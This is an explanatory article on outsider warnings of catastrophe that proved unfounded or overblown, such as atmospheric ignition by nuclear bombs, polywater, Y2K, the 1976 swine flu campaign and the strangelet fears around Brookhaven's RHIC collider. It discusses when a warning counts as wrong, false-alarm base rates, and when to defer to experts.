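# Outsider catastrophe alarms that proved unfounded or overblown

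## What counts as an outsider alarm, and how to tell whether it was wrong

An outsider catastrophe alarm is a warning of large-scale disaster from someone with no standing in the field best placed to judge the danger, or from anyone if no such field exists. People have raised such alarms over physics experiments, earthquakes, famine, computer failures and machines that nobody has yet built. Some were right. Others were based on a mechanism that could not work, or on a real problem that could do far less damage than predicted. It can be difficult to tell which of these happened, even decades later, partly because the answer depends on what people mean by "outsider" and "wrong".

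In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator under the Swiss-French border. They feared that its collisions might make small black holes and destroy the Earth. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*. CERN, which runs the collider, had by then formally reviewed its safety twice, in 2003 and 2007.

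The programmer Robert Bemer published warnings in 1971 and 1979 about a real fault in computer code, which stored only the last two digits of the year. According to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*, the warnings stirred little interest and changed nothing. Although his own profession ignored him, Bemer was an insider who worked at IBM and had already devised a way to store all four digits.

### Who is an outsider

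A person is an outsider only in relation to a particular field. The philosopher Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, defines a field as a set of questions, which may be much narrower than a university discipline. An expert has, at a given time, enough relevant evidence and enough skill in interpreting it to answer those questions responsibly. Experts in this sense can still be wrong. Newton was an expert in the physics of his day, though many of his views were mistaken. Expertise in one field also doesn't make someone an expert in another. Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later asserted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such benefits, Pauling accused them of fraud.

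A person who sounds an alarm may be a specialist in the responsible field, as Bemer was, or a specialist in something else, with real skills that may not be the ones the question needs. Laypeople who contradict the responsible field are outsiders too, and Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, count them as trespassers alongside experts like Pauling. Where no field is responsible, everyone in the debate is an outsider, including those who say there is nothing to fear.

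Real people fit these positions imperfectly. The Honolulu Advertiser reported that Wagner had studied physics and done cosmic-ray research at Berkeley, which puts him much closer to the subject than most litigants. Many questions also straddle fields. Ballantyne calls them "hybridized" and gives the example of what caused the end-Cretaceous mass extinction, which takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography to answer. Predictions of catastrophe are very often hybridized. A programmer can establish that a program will misread a date, but it takes people who know waterworks to judge whether the water supply will then fail.

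The Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne never settles who gets to decide who is trespassing. In the debate *Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka trusting experts*, Habryka raises a similar problem, using theologians as his example. They have thought longest about whether God exists, and most of them think so, but it is far from obvious that everyone else should therefore defer to them. The objection has force, so "outsider" can describe a person's position relative to a field, but whether their alarm was wrong has to be judged from the evidence about the claimed danger.

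It also matters whose claim is being judged, because the person who first raises a worry is often not the one who makes it famous. Bemer warned in 1979 that if programmers dropped the first two digits of the year, "the program may well fail from ambiguity." Twenty years later the Canadian computer engineer Peter de Jager was warning of a world without water or power, according to Time's *The History and the Hype*. De Jager had also found a real fault. In an oral history from Columbia Engineering, he describes setting his own computer to a few minutes before midnight on the last day of 1999, switching it off, and finding ten minutes later that it gave the year as 1984. He wrote about the problem for *Computerworld* in 1993, and the magazine supplied the headline "Doomsday 2000". The claim grew at each step and moved from software into water and electricity supply, where a programmer has no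 special standing, so refuting the largest version would not refute Bemer's.

### How an alarm can end

An alarm is unfounded if its claimed mechanism does not exist or could not have worked. It is overblown if the problem was real but the predicted scale or speed was far too high. If people prevented the harm by acting on the warning, the catastrophe was averted and the warning was a good one. An alarm is vindicated if evidence or events later confirmed its central claim.

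Choosing which of these words fits an alarm is a judgment, and how firmly anyone can make it depends on how the alarm was resolved. Sometimes specialists refute an alarm in advance, by analysis. Electricity Forum's *Fears that giant Collider may create a black hole* mentions that Emil Konopinski had the job of calculating, before the first test of a nuclear bomb, whether the explosion would set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists likewise responded to fears about particle colliders by publishing reasons to think the machines were safe before switching them on. Such a refutation is only as reliable as the analysis behind it, which few people outside the field can check.

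Events can refute other alarms if the claim is specific enough to fail, such as a forecast of an earthquake on a given date or of famines within a given decade. Officials can make the same mistake as outsiders. A well-documented example is the American swine flu scare of 1976, which Hansen and Tickner reconstruct in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill that January, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the influenza of 1918–1919, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population of 200 million, at a cost of $135 million for the vaccine, and reached about 40 million. No epidemic came, and vaccinating a fifth of the country can hardly explain that, so the forecast was wrong.

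The alarm would be harder to judge if the programme had reached everyone. When a warning leads to large preventive work and the disaster then fails to appear, judging the warning means estimating what would have happened without the work, which nobody can observe. The dispute over the Y2K bug, as the two-digit fault became known, is of this kind, because companies and governments repaired a great many systems before 2000. Some other alarms have never been tested. Nobody has built the self-copying nanomachines behind the fear of "grey goo", so that fear has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

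### Why "nothing happened" is weak evidence

The best-known reason to be cautious about calling an alarm wrong is that people may have heeded it and prevented the catastrophe. The more fully they succeeded, the more the warning looks like a false alarm in retrospect.

Luck also affects whether an alarm looks wrong. If someone gives a disaster a one-in-ten chance and it doesn't happen, that barely counts against the claim, though many such predictions in a row without a disaster would. It counts heavily against someone who said the disaster was certain. How wrong an alarm was therefore depends largely on what the person originally claimed, and people who exaggerate an alarm tend to leave out the odds.

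Some alarms take years to judge because the harm would be slow to appear. Hansen and Tickner call an alarm false only if there is at least "high confidence" in the evidence that the danger was absent, which they place at 67 to 95 per cent on a scale borrowed from climate science. Many supposed false alarms fail that standard, and in their view critics have mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. Their example is the fear that mobile phones cause brain tumours. When they wrote, most reviews had found that phones were probably harmless over less than ten years of use, but tumours can take longer than that to develop, so they classed the case as "the jury is still out". This demanding standard suits slow-acting hazards better than dated predictions, such as an earthquake forecast for a particular week, which can be checked as soon as the week is over.

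The track record of extinction predictions is hard to interpret because of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because people can observe only outcomes that leave somebody alive. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates drawn from past frequencies will therefore systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that leave no observers. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that humans could never find such an event in their own past, but denies that this biases the estimates. Either way, "Every past prediction of human extinction has failed" would be true in any world that still had people to say it, however high the risk had been. The effect does not apply to famines, earthquakes or computer failures, which leave plenty of witnesses.

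### False positives and base rates

A false positive is a warning, or a measure taken on a warning, where there was no serious danger. A false negative is a real danger that people missed or ignored. Weather forecasters track both. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that in the United States about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms, and forecasters issue warnings for about seven in ten tornadoes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 storms produce a tornado. At those rates, forecasters would warn of 70 tornadoes, miss 30 and issue 210 false alarms, and the other 9,690 storms would have neither a warning nor a tornado.

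| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 70 | 210 | 280 |
| No warning | 30 | 9,690 | 9,720 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of cases of a given kind that turn out a given way. The base rate of tornadoes is 1 per cent among all storms and 25 per cent (70 out of 280) among storms with a warning. So most warnings are false, but a warning makes a tornado 25 times as likely as before. A person who hears only that three-quarters of warnings are false might stay out of the cellar when it would be sensible to go down. Three wasted trips for each useful one are worth making if the trip is short and the tornado deadly, but not if each trip costs a year's income.

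Even for tornado warnings, the number of false alarms depends on the scoring rule. A warning counts as false if the tornado arrives at a different place or time than predicted, though people who sheltered from it may think the warning was right. The rules vary much more for social alarms. Hansen and Tickner count a false positive only where a regulator acted. This excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no authority withdrew the vaccine. Yet large studies found no link, and vaccination in Britain fell for a time.

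Choosing the reference class, the set of past cases from which one takes the base rate, is harder. Unlike storms, warnings of catastrophe are few and varied, so a sceptic who files a new one with failed prophecies of doom will get a very different starting estimate from a believer who files it with early warnings about asbestos. Careful people can go wrong even with a class that seems obvious. One reason for alarm in 1976 was that every known new strain of influenza had caused a major epidemic. That base rate of 100 per cent came from very few cases, and the sample may also have been biased, because a strain that infected a few people and died out would probably have escaped notice.

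### Trusting one's own judgment

Failed alarms are worth studying closely because some thoughtful people defend the practice that produces them. Karnofsky argues in *AI Timelines* that some large questions, including when AI will transform the world, have no field of experts devoted to them, and that waiting for a consensus could mean waiting until it is too late to act. He thinks a person who has investigated a conclusion as far as is practical, and found no flaw except the missing consensus, should take it seriously. He had outside specialists review the technical reports he relied on, and he hopes wider attention will draw out any rebuttal that exists. But he accepts "some risk of self-delusion and insularity" in order to do right when it matters most.

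Mistaken alarms also harm other people. Ballantyne points out that trespassers can mislead bystanders and force experts to spend time on corrections. The 1976 vaccination campaign caused some deaths. False alarms may also make the public less willing to listen, though the evidence is mixed. Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual rate of false tornado alarms did not predict whether people took shelter. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio raises expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. Because the survey relied on self-reports, the casualty figures probably deserve more weight.

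Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, would give outsiders almost no licence to overrule experts. He advises finding the plausible expert class for a question and believing what it believes, or holding no confident view if its members disagree. He writes that most mavericks who think they have evidence that overturns a consensus are mistaken, and that the natural test is to publish the evidence and see whether the experts change their minds. If there is no official field, the relevant class may be the intelligent people who have thought hard about the topic, and a maverick whose confidence they do not share should give it up. Karnofsky also wants arguments published and attacked, but he treats a lack of replies from qualified people as a reason to press on, while Lewis would treat it as a reason for doubt.

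In *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky argues that people should decide case by case whether to trust themselves over a particular part of society, rather than follow a general rule of deference, and should check the results whenever possible. He once feared that his girlfriend was having a stroke when she saw lopsided blobs of colour. She had a migraine, but he had read a lot about exotic brain damage and nothing about migraines. On another occasion, he used the internet to work out that a fungus was causing his dandruff and cured it with an imported shampoo, eight years after a dermatologist had diagnosed eczema. He concluded that he should not fully trust either his doctors or himself.

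That method works because dandruff either clears up or does not, and a person can learn from the result. Someone warning of a catastrophe gets almost no such practice, because the test may come once or never, and a quiet outcome is ambiguous for the reasons above. That leaves studying the alarms other people raised and asking, in each case, what they claimed and who was in a position to answer them.

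## The burning atmosphere and polywater: two fears of a runaway reaction

The fear that a nuclear bomb could set the atmosphere on fire began among the people designing the bomb. An outsider took it up about thirty years later, long after most specialists had stopped worrying about it. In July 1942 a small group of theoretical physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. In 1941 Enrico Fermi had suggested that a fission explosion, which splits heavy nuclei, might be hot enough to start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium. Teller then wondered whether a bomb could also start fusion in the air. Two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, and if a bomb made the air hot enough for this to happen, that energy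 might heat the next layer of air, and so on around the planet.

Bethe told the story in a 1991 interview, which Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, called a runaway reaction in the atmosphere "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Bethe said Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

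Other accounts describe more doubt. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Oppenheimer and Compton discussed the problem at Compton's holiday home on a Michigan lake and concluded that they needed further experiments. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so nobody could rule out ignition. In a comment reproduced in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), the historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was sick of the subject and played down how much concern there had been. This seems likely, because people don't usually ask for a second check on something they consider absurd, and Wellerstein mentions that in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under Gregory Breit to redo the calculation from first principles. Breit's group came to essentially the same conclusion.

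### Energy gained and energy lost

In August 1946, a year after the Trinity test of the first nuclear bomb, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the case against ignition in a secret report. Bethe maintained that Konopinski had settled the question before Trinity, so much of the reasoning is probably older than the report.

Burning can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The three men calculated the rates of energy gain and loss separately over a range of temperatures, and where they were unsure of a number, they chose the value that made ignition more likely.

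To calculate the energy gains, they concentrated on collisions between two nuclei of nitrogen-14, the main ingredient of air, which break up more easily than oxygen nuclei. They assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the maximum for what Wiescher and Langanke describe as the most energetic likely outcome, a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). They also needed the cross-section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, which determines how often collisions lead to fusion. Having no measurements, they took it from the physical size of the nuclei, as if every direct hit caused a reaction. But both nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so slow ones rarely get close enough to fuse. A second version of the calculation allowed for this repulsion.

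The losses come mainly from electrons. Fast nuclei share some of their energy with electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes and can't keep the reaction going. Because a heavy particle passes energy to a light one inefficiently, the electrons stay much cooler than the nuclei, which limits the loss. The paper therefore had to calculate, for each temperature of the nuclei, the electron temperature at which the energy electrons gain from the nuclei equals the energy they lose as X-rays.

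They then divided one rate by the other:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

The burning dies out if the safety factor is above 1, and they found that it was above 1 at every temperature. However, it fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. Wellerstein points out that they considered this uncomfortably low, given how uncertain the inputs were.

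A margin of 1.6 would be alarming if a bomb could produce that temperature, but Bethe put the air around a bomb of the time at roughly a million degrees, about a hundred thousand times cooler. The hot region would also have to be large, because an alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air before giving up its energy, and a much smaller fireball would leak energy into cold air. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, even if all the energy went into the air. In such a large fireball, some of the X-rays would also hit hot electrons on the way out and carry off more energy, which raises the safety factor.

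Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that the study left open a distant chance that burning might spread in some more complicated way than it had modelled. The study called further work highly desirable because its argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. It also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination.

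Bethe had by then made a public case using different evidence, the behaviour of stars. The US Navy was planning to explode a bomb under water, and some scientists outside nuclear physics worried that it might set off a runaway reaction in the sea. One of them, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied matter at high pressure, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics but thought the argument for running even a tiny risk of such a catastrophe was very weak. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, Bethe (1946) pointed out that the centres of ordinary stars, at about 20 million degrees, are much hotter than the surroundings of a bomb and contain the same common elements as air and water. Even there, protons take several million years to use up the carbon, about a hundred trillion times slower than an explosion. A star can keep burning at this rate because its heat escapes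 very slowly, whereas a small hot patch of sea would cool almost at once.

Bethe also answered the charge that he was stretching known physics too far. The particles near a bomb have less energy than those physicists were already using in laboratories, and he thought it much safer to extend theory to lower energies than to higher ones. The main danger was an undiscovered resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually easily, but he reported that even the strongest possible resonance would leave the reaction many powers of ten too weak. He treated the stars only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' figures for their internal temperatures came from theory. He also wanted a new calculation before any test of a much improved bomb.

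In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee made the missing measurements with an accelerator built for the purpose. One of them, Alexander Zucker, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the data mattered. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nitrogen proved less likely to fuse than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, and the air did not ignite. The measurements are better evidence than the uneventful tests, because nobody would have survived a test that ignited the atmosphere.

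### Compton's "three in a million"

Most people who have heard of this episode know it through a number that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, when she wrote about a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton told her that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had proved to be more than about three in a million. Buck added, "Calculation proved the figures slightly less".

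This contains two claims. One is that Compton had a limit in mind, which anyone can set without doing any physics. The other is that somebody calculated the actual chance and found it was just below the limit. Bethe denied that anyone had calculated such a probability, and the report supports him. Kent found no risk estimate in it, nor any result from which one could be derived. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared two rates of energy flow and found that the losses were larger at every temperature. They could still have overlooked something, and their equations don't measure the chance of that. When Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

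Whether Compton really set the limit is less clear. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* argues that he probably did, because he never disputed Buck's account, though he lived until 1962 and was still lecturing in his last weeks. Kent draws the same inference, reasoning that Compton would have wanted to clear himself of gambling with humanity's future if Buck had got it wrong. But Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood. The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus, doubts how much of the interview took place, since many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Compton's silence is modest evidence that he had said something of the kind. But the calculation is still missing, and the claim that the risk came out "slightly less" is almost certainly false.

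Bethe also suggested how the misunderstanding might have arisen. He told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations, or Konopinski's much better ones, and that the idea was still "spooking" Compton years later. At Trinity, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, the chemist who was president of Harvard, briefly thought it had when he saw the flash. Even within the project, some senior people seem to have known more about the fear than about the calculations that answered it.

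The number has also changed in the retelling. In both of his articles, Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is one-ninth of Buck's figure.

### Dudley brings the fear back

Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, was closer to the subject than most outsiders, but he was not a specialist in fusion or weapons. In November 1975 he published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He warned that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans, and he cited Buck's three in a million as the official estimate of the risk. He wanted scientists to redo the calculations with modern computers.

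By then, both main answers were public. The government had declassified the 1946 report in February 1973, and Bethe's article had appeared 29 years before Dudley's in the same magazine.

Bethe replied in 1976 that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He had been less emphatic just after the war, when Time reported him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". He had some reason to be firmer in 1976, because physicists had since measured the reactions and exploded much larger bombs. He shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war but saw no need to support it with a nonexistent danger.

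The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons, gave a more detailed answer. Its director, Batzel (1975), sent *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* to the government's energy research agency a month after Dudley's article appeared. He declined to discuss some of Dudley's ideas, including variable half-lives and "aether energy", which have no place in accepted physics, but he addressed the rest one by one.

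Dudley's argument depended on nitrogen fusing easily. By 1975 physicists had measured the reactions at energies near the 8.6 MeV that two nitrogen nuclei need to overcome their repulsion, and below that point fusion dropped off much as theory predicted. Batzel knew of no way to reach even a tenth of the required temperature. He also calculated that the air could not supply the heat itself. Even if all the nitrogen in a volume of air fused, the temperature would be below 1.5 thousand electronvolts, thousands of times too low, with over 99 per cent of the energy in radiation.

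Livermore also ran the new simulations, using assumptions that heavily favoured disaster. For the air, the team assumed that a 375-megaton bomb exploded in a fraction of a microsecond and that nitrogen was five times as reactive as the physical size of its nuclei would suggest. The reactions soon stopped, after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. For the sea, the team assumed a 500-megaton source and more than a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium, and fusion added 0.006 per cent to the source's energy. Batzel reported that burning did not spread even through an imaginary ocean of pure heavy water.

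Dudley accepted some of the criticism but moved his argument to ordinary hydrogen, which the oceans contain in vast amounts. The *Bulletin*'s editor ended the exchange, remarking that another reply from Bethe might set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. The editor explained that two ordinary hydrogen nuclei fuse quite differently from two deuterium nuclei and need conditions like those inside the Sun. Even there the process is extremely slow, because one of the protons must turn into a neutron during the collision. Bethe had estimated in 1946 that a star would take billions of years to use up its hydrogen this way.

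Each of Dudley's main premises was wrong. There was no official probability, nitrogen was far too hard to burn, and the hydrogen in the sea was either too unreactive or, in the case of deuterium, too scarce. According to Wellerstein, Livermore scientists later calculated that for the oceans to burn, they would need about twenty times as much deuterium as they have, and even then igniting them would take a bomb of many millions of megatons.

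### Polywater

The fear of polywater arose differently, because for a few years many good chemists believed the dangerous substance existed. In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, in the Russian town of Kostroma, noticed that water vapour condensing in very narrow glass tubes sometimes formed a liquid with odd properties. Boris Deryagin, a leading surface chemist in Moscow, took up the work. He and his colleagues reported that the liquid was denser and much more viscous than water, froze at around −40 °C and boiled well above 100 °C.

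Western laboratories began repeating the experiments after Deryagin described them in England in 1966. In June 1969 Ellis Lippincott and colleagues reported in *Science* that the liquid absorbed infrared light in a pattern that matched no substance they knew. They proposed that its molecules had linked into a polymer, and named it polywater.

That October *Nature* printed a letter from F. J. Donahoe, a physicist at Wilkes College in Pennsylvania. He reasoned that if polywater was more stable than ordinary water, as the chemists claimed, ordinary water might survive only because nothing had yet started the change, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until an ice crystal touches it. A trace of polywater that escaped from a laboratory might then grow by converting the water around it, and eventually the oceans. Donahoe called it the most dangerous material on Earth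 and wanted researchers to handle it like a deadly virus until someone had evidence that it was safe.

Kurt Vonnegut had already used the idea in his novel *Cat's Cradle* (1963), in which a shard of "ice-nine", a form of ice that stays solid at room temperature, falls into the sea and freezes the world's oceans. According to *Nautilus*, the idea came from the chemist Irving Langmuir, who had suggested it to H. G. Wells in the 1930s.

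Donahoe's critics replied that polywater should already have formed in nature. The recipe was little more than water vapour and quartz, one of the most common minerals on Earth, and water has been condensing in cracks in quartz for billions of years. If a few droplets of polywater could convert the rest, there should be no ordinary water left. This is a good argument, similar to Bethe's argument from the stars, but it depends on the natural and laboratory conditions being alike in whatever respect matters.

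Polywater was difficult to analyse because researchers could make only minute amounts of it. When Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto of Bell Laboratories succeeded in 1970, they found high concentrations of sodium, chloride, sulphate and other impurities. Rousseau then collected the sweat from his shirt after a game of handball and found that its infrared spectrum closely matched the published spectrum of polywater. Dissolved material also explains the other odd properties, because it lowers water's freezing point, raises its boiling point and makes it denser. In 1973 Deryagin and his colleague Nikolai Churaev accepted in *Nature* that the strange properties came from impurities, including silica from the quartz.

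Both alarms were unfounded, but they were settled at different times and for different reasons. Physicists could rule out a burning atmosphere in advance, because the bomb would heat the air only to energies at which they already understood how nuclei behave. Their answer depended on the calculation being right, which is why Teller had it repeated and why the later measurements mattered. No one could have done the same for polywater, since no one had a reliable theory of how it formed or how fast it might spread. Until 1970 the best reassurance was that the oceans had not already turned into it. Once chemists had shown that polywater did not exist, no calculation was needed to dismiss Donahoe's fear. Physicists would later face a similar fear about strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter on contact.

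The two outsiders also made nearly opposite mistakes. Dudley disagreed with specialists who had studied the question for three decades and whose answers he could have read. Donahoe believed the specialists' claims about polywater and reasoned sensibly from them, so deferring to them even more would not have corrected his belief that it existed.

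## Strangelets at the Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Beams of gold nuclei would travel in opposite directions around two rings, each 2.4 miles long, and collide at nearly the speed of light. Physicists hoped to melt the protons and neutrons into the quarks and gluons inside them. Those particles had last moved freely about a microsecond after the Big Bang.

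RHIC raised concern because it would collide hundreds of quarks in one tiny volume, which was new. The total energy of a collision was not the worry. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues point out in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that if total energy were the measure of danger, a batter hitting a fastball would be performing a far more dangerous experiment. Other colliders had also smashed individual quarks together harder than RHIC would.

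That July *Scientific American* printed a letter titled "Black holes at Brookhaven" from Walter Wagner, an outsider who later sued over the Large Hadron Collider. Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, brought up strangelets instead in his reply, comparing them to "ice-9", the fictional ice of *Cat's Cradle*. On 18 July *The Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, suspected that Wilczek's comment had set off the scare.

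### Strange matter

The idea of strangelets came from respectable physics. Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier, and particles that contain one usually fall apart within about a billionth of a second. Strange quarks can last longer when many quarks are packed together. No two identical quarks can occupy the same state, so each added quark must take a state of higher energy. Eventually, turning an up or down quark into a strange one may lower the total energy, despite the extra mass. This may happen under the enormous pressure inside neutron stars.

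In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that such "strange matter" might be more stable than ordinary nuclei even without the pressure. The survival of ordinary nuclei doesn't rule this out, because a nucleus would have to convert many of its quarks into strange quarks at once to become strange matter. A strangelet would be a small lump of strange matter, about as heavy as a nucleus.

The danger of a strangelet depends mainly on its electric charge. A positive one would gather electrons and behave like an odd kind of atom, and its charge would repel other nuclei. A negative one would attract the nearest nucleus and absorb it. That would make it positive, but it might then capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract another nucleus. According to Dar and colleagues, the strangelet would be heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth once it reached about 0.3 billionths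 of a gram, and it might eventually turn the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

### Five conditions for a disaster

John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked four physicists to review the fears: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself. They gave most of their attention to strangelets. Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, lists five things that all had to be true for the disaster to happen:

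1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Strangelets with a negative charge can be stable.
3. Gold collisions at RHIC can produce negative strangelets that last long enough to matter.
4. Such a strangelet can survive the collisions that slow it down in the surrounding material.
5. It then fuses with nuclei and grows without stopping until it has consumed the Earth.

Kent writes that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing, but he thought the last two would be plausible if the first three were true.

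Jaffe and colleagues thought stable strange matter was unlikely, but they could not rule it out because nobody could calculate its properties reliably. They had a better argument that it would be positively charged. Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks would have no net charge, but strange quarks are heavier and so should be slightly scarcer, which leaves a positive charge. Stronger forces between the quarks could reverse this, but they would also tend to push strange matter apart.

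The best argument was about production. Strangelets, if they exist, are fragile and cold, and collisions at RHIC would be hotter than a trillion degrees. Physicists compared the task to making an ice cube in a furnace. To put a number on it, the committee imagined a strangelet as heavy as 20 protons with a charge of −1, which would need 22 strange quarks. Experiments at an older Brookhaven accelerator, the AGS, had shown how rarely particles stick together after a collision. A cluster of two is common, but each further proton or neutron cuts the odds to about 0.02 of what they were, and the committee took a factor of 0.2 for each strange quark:

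0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

The estimate is one strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions (a one followed by 46 zeros), while RHIC planned about 200 billion collisions in ten years. The committee considered this a generous overestimate because it assumed that a cluster of ordinary particles would always rearrange itself into strange matter. The estimate extrapolates a pattern far beyond the data, but the risk would still be negligible if the estimate were too low by a factor of a trillion.

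Wagner had also suggested, in private correspondence, that an atom with a positive strangelet at its core would fuse with light elements and grow. The committee calculated that a strangelet with a charge of 6 would fuse with hydrogen at room temperature about 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ times a second. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found one place where a positive charge would give no protection, the interior of the Sun. He recommended care with old detector parts, which people sometimes reuse in spacecraft.

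### What the Moon and the stars show

Theory had left some doubt, so both groups of physicists also looked for evidence in space. Cosmic rays are fast-moving particles, some of them heavy nuclei. According to the cosmic-ray argument, collider collisions are safe because nature has long produced similar or stronger ones without disaster. If colliding heavy nuclei could make dangerous strangelets, some should have done so already.

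The committee chose the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it and plenty of iron in its soil. Cosmic-ray iron nuclei strike iron nuclei there about 60 billion times a second at AGS energies or above, or about 10²⁸ times in five billion years. But a strangelet made this way would be moving fast and would probably break up before it stopped. RHIC's beams would meet head-on, so a strangelet made there could be almost at rest. The committee allowed for this difference by dividing the lunar total by a million.

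That left the equivalent of 10²² trials. Since the Moon survived them, the chance that one collision produces a dangerous strangelet should be no more than about one in 10²². Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years gives an upper limit of 2 in 100 billion for the total risk. The committee repeated the calculation with collisions that were more like RHIC's but rarer in nature. "Gold" here includes all nuclei about as heavy as gold or heavier.

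| Collisions counted | Number in the Moon's lifetime | After dividing by a million | Upper limit on risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 in 100 billion |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 in a million |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | No useful limit |

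The committee took the first row most seriously because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron was heavy enough to stand in for gold. But the last row, which matches RHIC most closely, gives no reassurance.

Dar and colleagues found another gap. If collisions produced strangelets only at rest relative to the centre of the collision, strangelets made at RHIC would stay still, but those made on the Moon would hit the ground at nearly the speed of light and none would survive. The committee called this scenario "bizarre", and Dar and colleagues also thought it contrary to what physicists expected, but they wanted an argument that would hold even then.

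They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Such collisions are rare, but any strangelets they produced would be slow and would gather in the gas from which stars form. If *p* is the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet, the gas for a star like the Sun would contain on average about 10¹⁶ × *p* of them after ten billion years. One would be enough to convert the star, in an explosion resembling a supernova. A galaxy of 25 billion stars would then have 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* of these explosions a year. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could account for at most half that number without anyone noticing. This makes *p* less than 10⁻¹⁹, which limits the risk from ten years of RHIC to 2 in 100 million. If strangelets destroyed planets and stars very slowly, the limit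 was a weaker 2 in a million.

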